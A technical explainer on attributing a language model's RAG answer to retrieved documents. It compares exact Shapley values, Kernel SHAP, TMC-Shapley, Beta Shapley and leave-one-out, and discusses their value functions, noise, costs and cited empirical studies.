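# Estimating Shapley values of retrieved documents for a language model's answer: Kernel SHAP, TMC-Shapley, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out

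## Dividing credit for an answer among retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever picks a handful of passages from a large collection, the system adds them to the prompt with the question, and a language model writes an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they coupled a text generator to an index of 21 million Wikipedia chunks of 100 words each. They described the searchable index as one memory and the facts that training left in the model's weights as another, "parametric" memory. An answer can draw on either. On questions from the Natural Questions benchmark where no retrieved chunk contained the right answer, their system still got 11.8% right, presumably using parametric memory for some and passages that only hinted at the answer for others.

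Their generator read each chunk separately and then combined the predictions, so the weight on each chunk was visible at every word. When one version of the system wrote the word "Sun", most of the weight was on a passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. After that word the weights evened out, because the generator could complete the title from its parameters. Present-day systems usually put all the passages into one prompt, which produces no such weights, so anyone who wants to know which documents influenced the answer has to work it out from outside the system. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, want this information for debugging (finding the document that misled the model), for tuning the retriever and for giving users some reason to trust the output. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, want it for compensating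 publishers, who lose the visits that used to pay for their pages when AI search answers questions directly. Any compensation scheme needs a number for each source.

### Influence is different from support

The documents that influenced an answer can differ from the documents that support it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, used "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support a statement and "contributive attribution" for finding sources that caused the model to produce it. They discussed contributive attribution mainly for training data, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the distinction to texts in the prompt. If a model misreads a sentence in a document and writes something false that no document supports, a corroborative method may return nothing, while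 a contributive method should identify the misread sentence.

Conversely, a model can cite a document that had no part in producing its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and uses the example question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that says the same. The citation is correct because the document supports the claim, but a reader can't tell from the answer and citation alone whether the model used the document.

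In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model's citations follow surface wording. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages per question and had it cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the Heath Ledger article. After the four words were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences across three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for only 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. Because the matching words were added deliberately, these figures are weaker evidence about how often citations are wrong when nobody has tampered with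 the passages.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's claims came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have taken it from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims, depending on the model, and in the four larger of the six models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims still carried a citation. How often a model answered from memory depended a good deal on how implausible the false date was. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. All six models are small, the largest having about 15 billion parameters. But for every one of them, software that tests whether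 the passages support a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from those taken from the passages.

Shapley values and related measures belong on the contributive side. They come from removing documents from the prompt and recording what changes, which gives evidence about causes that comparing texts cannot, though the evidence is imperfect. Abbas and colleagues also tried removing each passage in turn and measuring how much less likely the answer became. This distinguished claims based on the passages from claims based on the model's memory with a score of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A passage that merely agrees with what the model would have written anyway can still make those words more probable, so a fall in probability when the passage is removed does not prove that the claim came from it.

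### The value function and the Shapley value

Let n be the number of retrieved documents, and let S be any subset of them, from none to all. The value function v(S) is a number that measures how well the model answers, or how likely it is to reproduce its original answer, when the only documents in the prompt are those in S. It could be a grade from a second model, for instance, or the probability of the original wording. The marginal contribution of document i to a subset S that lacks it is the change in value from adding i, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

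A document has many marginal contributions, one for each subset of the other documents it could join, and they can differ widely. A page that repeats another adds little when the other is already in the prompt, but it may add nearly everything when it is the only document there. This is common because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap (*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, 2026). Giving each document a single score requires choosing how to average these contributions.

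Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known average in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, for players who cooperate and must divide what they earn together. Here the players are the documents. Imagine adding them to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, with all n! orders equally likely. Write P for the set of documents that come before i. The Shapley value of i is its average marginal contribution on arrival:

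φ(i) = average over all orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is a subset of the players. The random order in which players join the coalition is used for averaging and is unrelated to the order of the documents in the prompt.

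Many orders put the same documents ahead of i, so one can group them and sum over subsets instead:

φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of documents in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the documents in S precede i in a random order, as MathWorld's *Shapley Value* page explains. There are |S|! ways to arrange the documents before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders. Every subset size from 0 to n − 1 therefore gets the same total weight, 1/n, shared equally among the subsets of that size. There are many subsets of each middling size, so each one gets little weight, while the empty set and the set of all the other documents get 1/n each.

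### An example with three documents

Take three documents. A and B are near-duplicates, and either of them answers most of the question; C supplies the rest. Suppose the values are:

- v(none) = 0
- v(A) = v(B) = 6 and v(C) = 2
- v(AB) = 7 and v(AC) = v(BC) = 9
- v(ABC) = 10

Having both A and B is barely better than having one of them. C is worth a little more next to A or B than alone, as a detail often is once the main point is there. Three documents have six orders:

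| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 |

In the order C, A, B, for example, adding C raises v from 0 to 2, adding A raises it to 9, and adding B raises it to 10. The column for A sums to 22, so its average over the six orders is 22/6, or 3.67. The column for C sums to 16, which gives 2.67. The subset formula gives the same value for A. Adding A to the empty set raises v by 6 (weight 1/3), adding it to B raises v by 1 (weight 1/6), adding it to C raises v by 7 (weight 1/6), and adding it to B and C together raises v by 1 (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 2 + 0.17 + 1.17 + 0.33 = 3.67.

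The near-duplicates split the credit for what they share. Shapley's 1967 paper has a similar result for a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. With two owners of one right glove each and one owner of a left glove, the values are about 17 cents for each right glove and 67 cents for the left one. A competitive market would push the price of right gloves to zero, but their Shapley values are positive because in some orders a right glove arrives while it is still needed. A and B get 3.67 each for the same reason, although neither adds more than 1 once the other is present.

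### The four axioms

The usual justification for this average is a theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule for turning value functions into scores that satisfies four conditions. Patel and colleagues list these conditions in their retrieval setting.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(all documents) − v(no documents). Each row of the table sums to 10 because each document's contribution is measured from the value reached with the documents before it, so the averages also sum to 10. Textbooks set v(no documents) to zero. A language model can often give a sensible answer without documents, but subtracting v(no documents) from every value of v, as Patel and colleagues do, makes it zero without changing any marginal contribution.

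Symmetry requires two documents to receive equal scores if each adds the same amount to v when joined to any subset containing neither, as A and B do. The null player condition gives a score of zero to a document that never changes v when added to a subset.

Additivity requires a document's score under u + w to equal its score under u plus its score under w, where u and w are value functions over the same documents and u + w adds their values for each subset.

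Shapley used three axioms. In the version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, one axiom covers both efficiency and null players by requiring that if only the documents in some group T ever affect v, the scores within T sum to v(T). Other sets of axioms lead to the same average. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced Kernel SHAP in 2017, replaced additivity with "consistency", which requires that a document whose marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another does not get a lower score in the first game. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample to their claim that consistency makes symmetry redundant.

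### What additivity does and does not require

Some retrieval papers get additivity wrong. Nematov and colleagues write that the Shapley axioms are "generally not satisfied" in RAG, arguing that their value function is non-additive and documents interact. Their condition for additivity is that, for two subsets with no document in common, v of the combined set equals the sum of the two separate values. In the example, this would require v(AB) to be 12, but it is 7.

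The Shapley value does not require v to be additive over documents. In van Batenburg's definition, a cooperative game is any function on subsets of players that gives zero to the empty set. This is the only requirement on v, so the four axioms hold for every value function built from a language model, however the documents interact. (Nematov and colleagues state the axiom correctly elsewhere in the same paper, as a claim about combined games.) If v were additive over documents, Shapley values would be unnecessary, because each document would add the same amount regardless of the order in which documents were added, and n runs with one document each would give every score.

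The example illustrates the additivity axiom. For all eight subsets, v is the sum of two games, u and w. In u, which scores the main part of the answer, A or B alone earns 6, the two together earn 7, and C adds nothing. In w, which scores the remaining detail, C alone earns 2, C with A or B or both earns 3, and any subset without C earns 0. The Shapley values for A, B and C are 3.5, 3.5 and 0 under u, and 0.17, 0.17 and 2.67 under w. A gets 0.17 under w because it adds one point in only one of the six orders, C, A, B. The sums are 3.67, 3.67 and 2.67, the same as under v, even though A and B overlap heavily in u and C's contribution in w depends on whether A or B is present.

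Additivity is useful in practice when v is the log-probability of an answer. This log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so additivity guarantees that a document's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the tokens. The misreading can lead to bad explanations. Nematov and colleagues suggest that two of the methods they test often perform comparably to exact Shapley values because the methods' linear models "uphold the additivity axiom". The exact values already satisfy that axiom, so something else must explain the good performance.

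### Exact scores and estimates

The axioms don't guarantee that a Shapley value measures what someone wants to know. A's Shapley value of 3.67 is exact, but it would mislead someone who asks whether A could have answered the question alone, since A alone scores 6 out of 10. It would also mislead someone who asks how much the answer's score would drop if A were deleted, which is 1 point. More computation can't fix these errors, because they come from the choice of what to calculate. Estimation introduces a separate kind of error, and it is needed when the exact value would take too many model runs. The number of subsets to run the model on grows from eight with three documents to 1,024 with ten.

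Four estimators recur in work on retrieved documents, and they differ in how they use evaluations, where one evaluation is one computation of v(S). Leave-one-out evaluates the full set, then removes each document in turn and scores it by how much v drops. TMC-Shapley draws random orders, adds documents one by one as in the table, and averages each document's marginal contributions, stopping an order early once v is close to its value for the full set. Beta Shapley also averages marginal contributions from sampled subsets, but lets the user weight some subset sizes more than others. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of subsets, fits a weighted linear model to the results, and uses each document's coefficient as its score.

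## How the value of a set of documents is measured, and what exact calculation costs

The exact calculation and all four estimators start from v(S), the value of a set of documents S. The choice of what v(S) measures can change the scores as much as the choice of estimator does. Most work on retrieved documents uses one of two value functions. The first measures how probable the original answer is when the model has only the documents in S. The second grades a new answer that the model writes from S.

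### Scoring the original answer

Nematov and colleagues use the first value function. The model answers the question once with all the documents in the prompt, and this answer stays the same from then on. For each subset S, a program builds a prompt from the question and the documents in S, and puts the original answer after it. The model reads the whole text in one pass and assigns each token of the answer a probability, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The value is the sum of the logarithms:

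v(S) = sum over all tokens t of the answer of log P(token t | earlier tokens, question, S)

Researchers call this teacher forcing. At every position the model receives the original answer's earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. If it continued from its own tokens, it might produce a different answer, and v(S) would no longer measure support for the original.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 when all the documents are present. Their product is 0.36, so v is log 0.36, or −1.02. Without the documents, the middle token's probability falls to 0.1, which lowers the product to 0.045 and v to −3.10. The difference in v is 2.08, the logarithm of 8, so the documents make the answer eight times as probable. By efficiency, their Shapley values sum to 2.08. A document with a score of 0.69, the logarithm of 2, roughly doubles the probability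 of the answer when added.

This method is fast because the model only reads a given text, which takes much less time than producing one token by token. But it needs the model's probabilities for tokens that the user supplies, and many commercial interfaces return only text. Patel and colleagues want a third party to be able to calculate the scores, so they avoid token probabilities. A second, open model could score the answer instead, as in some low-compute versions of leave-one-out, but the scores would then measure how the second model uses the documents.

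The logarithm also makes a rise in probability from 0.01% to 1% count as much as a rise from 1% to 100%, because both are hundredfold. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) instead uses plain probability, in a form that suits short answers. A model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics might write "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" from some subsets and "Marie Curie" from others. A document gets credit for an answer whenever adding it makes the model switch to that answer. Switches away from the answer don't count, so these scores need not sum to v(all documents) − v(no documents).

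### Grading a new answer

In the second method, the model answers the question again from the documents in S alone. A judge, a language model with a grading prompt, then scores the new answer. In the version Patel and colleagues describe, the judge returns a number from 0 to 1.

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) apply this method to Amazon reviews. For each of 48 questions about products, they retrieve eight reviews and have GPT-4o summarize them. GPT-4o also grades each summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covers the relevant information. For a question about the quality of a game controller, a review that compares it favorably with other controllers gets the highest Shapley value, 1.83. A review that mostly praises the fast shipping gets 0.17. The eight values sum to 9.00, the grade of the summary written from all eight reviews,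 as the efficiency property requires.

Grading works through any interface that returns text, but each evaluation takes at least two model runs, one of which has to write a full answer. The two methods also measure different things. A document that misleads the model into a wrong answer scores highly under the first method, because it makes the wrong wording more probable. Under grading, the same document lowers the grade if the judge can recognize the mistake, so its score may be negative. The first method is therefore useful for finding the cause of an error, while grading is probably better for deciding which publishers to pay.

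### Noise in the grades

Two answers that mean the same thing can get very different grades. Patel and colleagues compared two answers that both say Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and name the same two memoirs. The model wrote one from four relevant sources and the other from those four plus an irrelevant one. Each answer was graded ten times. One got 0.3 every time and the other got 1.0 every time, so more gradings would not have closed the gap. The irrelevant source thus appeared to change v by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

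Averaging over subsets dilutes such errors. With six documents, the Shapley formula gives a document's marginal contribution to one particular subset of four a weight of 1/30, so an error of 0.7 in that contribution moves the document's score by about 0.02. An error in v(all documents) moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. But the errors rarely cancel completely. An irrelevant document should be a null player and score zero, but Patel and colleagues found that such documents often got tiny nonzero scores. When comparing rankings, they therefore set scores below 0.05 to zero for every method except their own, which has less of this problem.

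Ye and Yoganarasimhan measured the random part of the noise on five questions with five reviews each. They generated three summaries from every subset of the reviews and graded each summary three times. Differences between summaries of the same reviews accounted for 53% of the variance in the grades, and differences between gradings of the same summary accounted for 47%. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output.

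In their main experiment, they average four gradings of one summary. This reduces the variance from grading but not the variance from writing the summary, so by their figures the total variance of v(S) falls by about a third. Writing several summaries would reduce both, but a summary has many more tokens than a grade and takes more compute to generate.

They then store one summary and one averaged grade for each subset, and calculate "exact" Shapley values from this table. These values are exact only for the stored grades. A new set of summaries would give a different table, and a different model would change it further. When they used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instead of GPT-4o to write the summaries, the typical question's Shapley values changed by 0.28 on average. Ye and Yoganarasimhan consider this small, because the best and worst reviews for a question typically differ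 by about 1.4. But it is about a quarter of the average Shapley value in their main experiment, which is 1.08. A user with no strong reason to prefer one summarizer gains little by reducing estimation error far below 0.28.

Changing the judge mattered less. The Shapley values obtained with Claude 3.5 Sonnet grading the summaries had a correlation of 0.915 with those obtained with GPT-4o.

### What the model already knows

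Both value functions measure only what the documents add to what the model learned in training. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model might give "Berlin" a probability of 0.98 without documents and 0.99 with them. The documents' scores then sum to log(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01, even if every document contains the answer. A low score can mean that a document is irrelevant or that it repeats information the model learned in training.

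Researchers have tried to keep prior knowledge out of their experiments. For one test, Nematov and colleagues wrote questions about invented facts, such as the weather in the fictional "Suvsambil", which no model could know. Patel and colleagues instructed the model to rely only on the supplied sources. Such an instruction also changes v, because Claude Sonnet 4 followed it too strictly and refused to answer some questions even when the sources contained enough information.

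Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how prior knowledge affects attribution. Because the training data of public models is mostly secret, they added knowledge themselves by training three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then compared each model with its original version. Their test set has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from the training collection and three from texts kept out of it.

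They ran four attribution methods on both versions of each model. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of removing passages, AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, TracLLM searches long prompts for influential passages, and TokenShapley calculates Shapley-style scores for single tokens from the model's internal states. If prior knowledge made no difference, each method should rank the six passages the same way before and after the training. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The lowest scores were barely above the roughly 0.32 expected from two random rankings of six passages.

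Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training collection. The best method labeled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experiment can't show how much of the change in rankings is due to prior knowledge, because training on unrelated texts might also have reshuffled them, and some of the methods may be unstable anyway. None of the four methods calculates exact Shapley values for whole documents, but exact values would still be sensitive to prior knowledge. Once a model has learned a passage's content, removing the passage lowers v by less, and no way of averaging the marginal contributions can restore the difference. In the experiment, scores fell after training for the three methods that use the answer's log-probability, but changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which doesn't use it.

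Trinh and colleagues regard the drop in scores as a failure. Their example is a passage that correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model already knows this, the passage gets a low score, and a system that filters by score might discard the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. This is a good objection if the purpose is verification, but the low score is correct if the purpose is to find out what retrieval changed. Using the scores to set payments is awkward, since a publisher could earn less from retrieval because the model had already learned from its articles in training.

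### Answer length, document order and position

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so longer answers tend to produce larger scores. Dividing v by the number of tokens in the answer makes scores easier to compare across questions. It doesn't change the ranking of documents for any one answer, because all their scores are divided by the same number.

It doesn't correct the imbalance between tokens, though. If removing a document cuts the probability of one rare name from nearly 1 to one in a million, v falls by 13.8. Twenty ordinary tokens would each have to lose half their probability to produce the same drop. A document that supplies one name can therefore outscore a document that informed several sentences. Grades avoid this problem but have a ceiling. Once a summary has 9 points out of 10, further documents can add at most one point.

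The order of the documents matters too. The Shapley formula treats v as a function of a set, but a prompt presents documents in a sequence, and models tend to give more weight to its beginning and end. Patel and colleagues tested this on 30 questions with two relevant sources each. Their method's overlap with human relevance labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when all sources were in random order. They therefore shuffle the sources before every model call so that no source always has the best position, but this makes v noisier. Keeping the original order makes v easier to reproduce, but each document's score includes any advantage from its position, so even identical documents can get different scores.

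Removing a document also moves the ones after it. If the third of ten documents is removed, the change in v combines the effect of losing that document with the effect of moving the seven after it up one place. Enouen and colleagues replace the words they remove from a prompt with filler tokens. This keeps the other words in position, but it gives the model a prompt unlike most of the text it was trained on.

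### The cost of evaluating every subset

Exact Shapley values require v for every subset of the documents, because every subset has a positive weight in the formula. With n documents, there are 2^n subsets. Once v is known for all of them, the scores of all n documents can be calculated without running the model again.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculate what exact calculation costs for eight reviews. It takes 255 evaluations, one for each subset except the empty set, which has a value of zero and needs no run. Each evaluation takes one summary and four gradings, so a single question requires 255 summaries and 1,020 gradings. With GPT-4o, this cost about $1.30 per question, or half a cent per subset, and each evaluation took about 3.5 seconds. The table applies these figures to other numbers of documents.

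| Documents | Subsets | Cost at half a cent each | Time if run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | $0.33 | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 256 | $1.30 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | $5 | 1 hour |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | $5,300 | 42 days |

The actual cost for 10 or 20 documents would be somewhat higher, because the average subset would be longer. The time could be much shorter, because the evaluations are independent and can run in parallel.

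These prices date from 2025. Ye and Yoganarasimhan quote $1.313 per million tokens for GPT-4o, so the $1.30 for one question paid for about a million tokens. The token count is a better guide when prices change. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, is 98.4% cheaper by their figures, which would lower the cost to about two cents a question. They estimate that a search engine with 400 million questions a month would pay $520 million a month with GPT-4o and $8.3 million with the small model. Exact scores are therefore too expensive to compute for every question on a large service, but affordable for an audit of a few hundred questions with eight or ten documents each. Nematov and colleagues tested three models on 200 questions with ten documents each, which took about 614,000 evaluations. Each evaluation used little computation because it needed only one pass over a fixed answer.

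Retrieving fewer documents also reduces the computation. Ye and Yoganarasimhan recalculated exact values with only the four most relevant reviews, which have only 16 subsets, and compared the ranking of those four with their ranking in the full set of eight. Kendall's tau averaged 0.91, and the order was identical for most questions. This is good evidence for the ranking of the top four, but it provides no scores for the reviews left out.

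### Counting distinct subsets

The amount of computation a method needs depends on how many different subsets it evaluates, which can be much smaller than the number of times it uses v. The Shapley formula uses two values of v for each marginal contribution, or n × 2^n in all. With eight documents that is 2,048 values, but they come from only 256 different subsets, so a program that stores each result needs only 256 evaluations.

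Repeats are also common when a method samples random orders. With eight documents, each order passes through eight nonempty subsets, so 32 orders use 256 values. Many of these are repeats, because every order ends with the full set and there are only eight possible subsets of size one and eight of size seven. On average, 32 random orders visit about 130 distinct subsets, roughly half as many as exact calculation needs. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan compare estimators, they count each subset once and reuse its stored grade when it comes up again.

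A program must store each subset's result without regard to the order of the documents. If it stores "A, B" and "B, A" as separate entries, it evaluates the same subset twice. In a test on ten questions, Patel and colleagues found that storing results by order tripled the number of tokens. They ignored order when calculating exact values but not when running the sampling methods, so the token counts they report for those methods are probably higher than necessary.

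Reusing a stored grade also reuses its error. If the grades are noisy, it may be better to use part of the budget to regrade some subsets than to evaluate new ones. Counting distinct subsets is a fair way to compare estimators on the same table of values, but it doesn't determine how much of the budget should go toward making each value reliable.

### Making each evaluation cheaper

Evaluations of different subsets share much of their computation, so software can save time by reusing it. Enouen and colleagues did this with T5-FiD, a model that encodes each document separately and combines the encodings only when it writes the answer. They encoded the documents once and then left out different ones at the writing stage, which reduced the time to compute document scores on one graphics processor from 5.25 minutes to 2.75 minutes. Writing the answers for 100 subsets at once reduced it further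 to 8.51 seconds, so most of the 37-fold gain came from batching. These times are for scores estimated from sampled orders of the documents.

They also adapted speculative decoding, in which the model checks a guessed text in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Their guesses are the answers the model has already given for other subsets. Different subsets of the same documents often lead to the same short answer, so the guesses are often right. When none is right, the model writes its answer token by token. For T5-FiD, speculative decoding alone cut the time to 1.41 minutes. A judge that is given only the question and the answer allows a similar saving, since it needs to grade each distinct answer only once. Scoring the original answer by its log-probability makes speculative decoding unnecessary, because the model writes nothing.

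Most current models read all the documents as one sequence, and their internal representation of a document depends on the text before it. Encoding every document once and later dropping some would therefore give a different result from encoding only the remaining documents. When prompts begin with the same text, the software can still store the model's internal state at the end of that text and reuse it for each prompt.

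This works well for exact calculation if the documents stay in the same order and the question comes after them. Every non-empty subset is then a smaller subset with one document added at the end, so the model reads only one new document per subset. For ten documents, the model does 1,023 document readings instead of 5,120. It still has to read the question and process an answer for every subset. Shuffling the documents before each call would lose most of the savings.

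None of these techniques reduces the number of subsets. Each additional document doubles that number, so even a 37-fold saving on every evaluation would allow only about five more documents.

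## Leave-one-out: removing each document once

Leave-one-out (LOO) needs the fewest evaluations of the four estimators. As a formula, document i's score is:

LOO(i) = v(all) − v(all without i)

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 evaluations for n documents, one with the full set and one with each document removed. Ten documents need 11 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values. At the half cent per evaluation that Ye and Yoganarasimhan paid, leave-one-out on eight reviews would cost about 4.5 cents instead of $1.30.

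### One subset size out of n

A document's leave-one-out score is one of the marginal contributions in the Shapley formula, the one from adding the document to all the others. The Shapley value gives this contribution a weight of 1/n and divides the remaining weight among smaller subsets. Leave-one-out gives it all the weight. In the three-document example, where A and B are near-duplicates and C supplies a missing detail, the marginal contributions by subset size are:

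| Document | Added to nothing | Added to one other (average) | Added to both others | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3.67 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3.67 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 |

A document's Shapley value is the average of the three middle columns, and its leave-one-out score is the last of those columns. The two methods rank the documents in opposite orders. The leave-one-out scores sum to 5, although the documents together raise v by 10.

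More computation can't close this gap. Once a program has the n + 1 values, the leave-one-out scores are exact and there is nothing left to sample. As an estimate of A's Shapley value, the score of 1 is all bias and no variance. (Beta Shapley approaches leave-one-out as the user shifts its weight to the largest subsets.)

Extra runs help when v is noisy, but they only bring the score closer to the true drop. Leave-one-out is quite sensitive to this noise because it doesn't average over different sets of documents. Suppose there are six documents and the grade for the five without i is wrong by 0.7, the size of error that Patel and colleagues saw between two equivalent answers. Document i's leave-one-out score is then also wrong by 0.7, but its Shapley value is wrong by only 0.12 because it gives that grade a weight of 1/6.

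### Duplicates and complements

Leave-one-out undervalues useful documents most when they are exact duplicates. Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe two reviews with the same good content and a third that adds nothing. Removing any one of the three leaves the summary unchanged, so all three score zero. A platform that dropped every review that scored zero would have none left to summarize.

Leave-one-out makes the opposite error when the model needs several documents together to answer. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born. Document D names the director, and document E gives that person's birthplace without mentioning the film. Then v(none) = v(D) = v(E) = 0 and v(DE) = 10. Removing either document lowers the value by 10, so the leave-one-out scores sum to 20, twice the total. The Shapley values are 5 and 5, because each document is added second in half of the orderings,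 and the second document adds all 10 points. With k documents that are all necessary, the leave-one-out scores sum to k times the total.

Dividing every score by the sum of the scores makes them add up to 1, but it doesn't correct each document's share of the credit. In the three-document example, C would get 60%, compared with 27% under Shapley. If all the documents are exact duplicates, the sum is zero, so the scores can't be divided by it.

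The sum is still useful as a warning. One more evaluation, v(none), gives the total that the scores should reach. A sum well below it suggests that the documents overlap, and a sum well above it suggests that they depend on each other. A matching sum does not rule out either, because the two effects can cancel. For example, two exact duplicates might be worth 10 points between them, and D and E another 10, but only together. The leave-one-out scores are then 0, 0, 10 and 10, which sum to the correct total of 20, but each document's Shapley value is 5.

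Retrieved documents often overlap. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one set of about 200 questions, each with 15 candidate quotes retrieved for relevance, 52% of the questions depended on a fact that more than one quote supported. A language model did the labeling, and two people checked a sample. In one report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears four times, in two charts and two sentences.

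To test what happens when a model loses one copy of a fact, they then gave four models six pages at a time and covered the passage or chart that the benchmark lists as the evidence. When another copy was on the pages, 76% to 94% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. Covering every known copy lowered this to between 20% and 53%. For facts with only one known location, covering it left 11% to 33% of answers correct. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large for all four.

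### When leave-one-out is the right measure

Leave-one-out is the right measure of what would happen if one document disappeared and everything else stayed, such as when a publisher withdraws a page or an engineer considers deleting a document to fix a wrong answer. A Shapley value would mislead them because it averages over many cases where other documents are also missing. If v is the log-probability of the original answer, though, the leave-one-out score only measures how much less likely that answer becomes. To see what the model would write instead, the engineer has to run it again without the document.

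The scores hold for one deletion at a time. In the three-document example, deleting only A or only B loses 1 point, but deleting both loses 8. Anyone using leave-one-out to shorten a prompt should therefore recompute the scores after each deletion.

A small drop also doesn't prove that the model ignored the document. Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether a passage is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact in it, and which copy of the fact the model read. Removing one passage shows whether it is necessary, and removing every copy of the fact tests whether the answer depends on it, but neither can show which copy the model read.

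The model can also remember a passage's content from training, and deleting the passage from the prompt doesn't remove that memory. When Abbas and colleagues removed all the passages at once, so that overlap between them no longer mattered, their score for telling remembered claims from passage-based ones rose only from 0.54–0.67 to 0.62–0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Overlap between passages is therefore probably only part of the problem.

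Leave-one-out scores are close to Shapley values when documents interact little. If a document adds the same amount to every subset, the two are equal, even if the other documents interact among themselves. C's leave-one-out score of 3 is close to its Shapley value of 2.67 because its marginal contribution only ranges from 2 to 3. Only a comparison with exact values can establish how often real retrieved documents behave like C.

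### Cheaper removal in long prompts

With ten documents, 11 evaluations are seldom a burden. The amount of computation matters more when someone wants a score for every sentence or paragraph of a long prompt. The model processes n − 1 pieces of text for each of the n removals, so the total amount of text processed grows roughly with the square of n. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts and tested them on three sets of questions whose prompts averaged 38 to 50 pieces. They use the log-probability of the original answer as v, and their main target model is Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

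The first shortcut is key-value caching, which reuses the model's stored internal state for text that prompts share at the start. When the program removes the seventh document, the model doesn't reread the first six. With ten documents, this reduces the reading from 90 documents to 45, a theoretical saving of a factor of 2. Liu and colleagues measured a factor of about 1.6. The scores stay the same apart from rounding error.

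Hierarchical removal starts with larger blocks. For a prompt of ten paragraphs, the program might remove each paragraph in turn, keep the two whose removal caused the largest drops, and then remove single sentences from a prompt containing only those two. This works if the drop from removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the drops from removing its sentences. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation between the two was 0.97. For long prompts, the number of model calls falls by a factor that approaches the number of sentences per paragraph. If a discarded paragraph repeated a fact from one of the two that remain, the surviving sentence with that fact would look more necessary than it was in the full prompt.

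In a third shortcut, the large model writes the answer, and a smaller "proxy" model from the same family calculates how probable that answer is after each removal. The scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter proxy reached 0.88. Proxies from a different family did somewhat worse. A more careful variant uses the proxy only to discard unpromising pieces, then scores the rest with the large model. When the 8-billion-parameter proxy kept ten pieces, they included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

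Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in the best cases, or about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with human labels of the important sentences. At a 300-fold speed-up, average precision, which measures how near the top the labeled sentences rank, was 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out.

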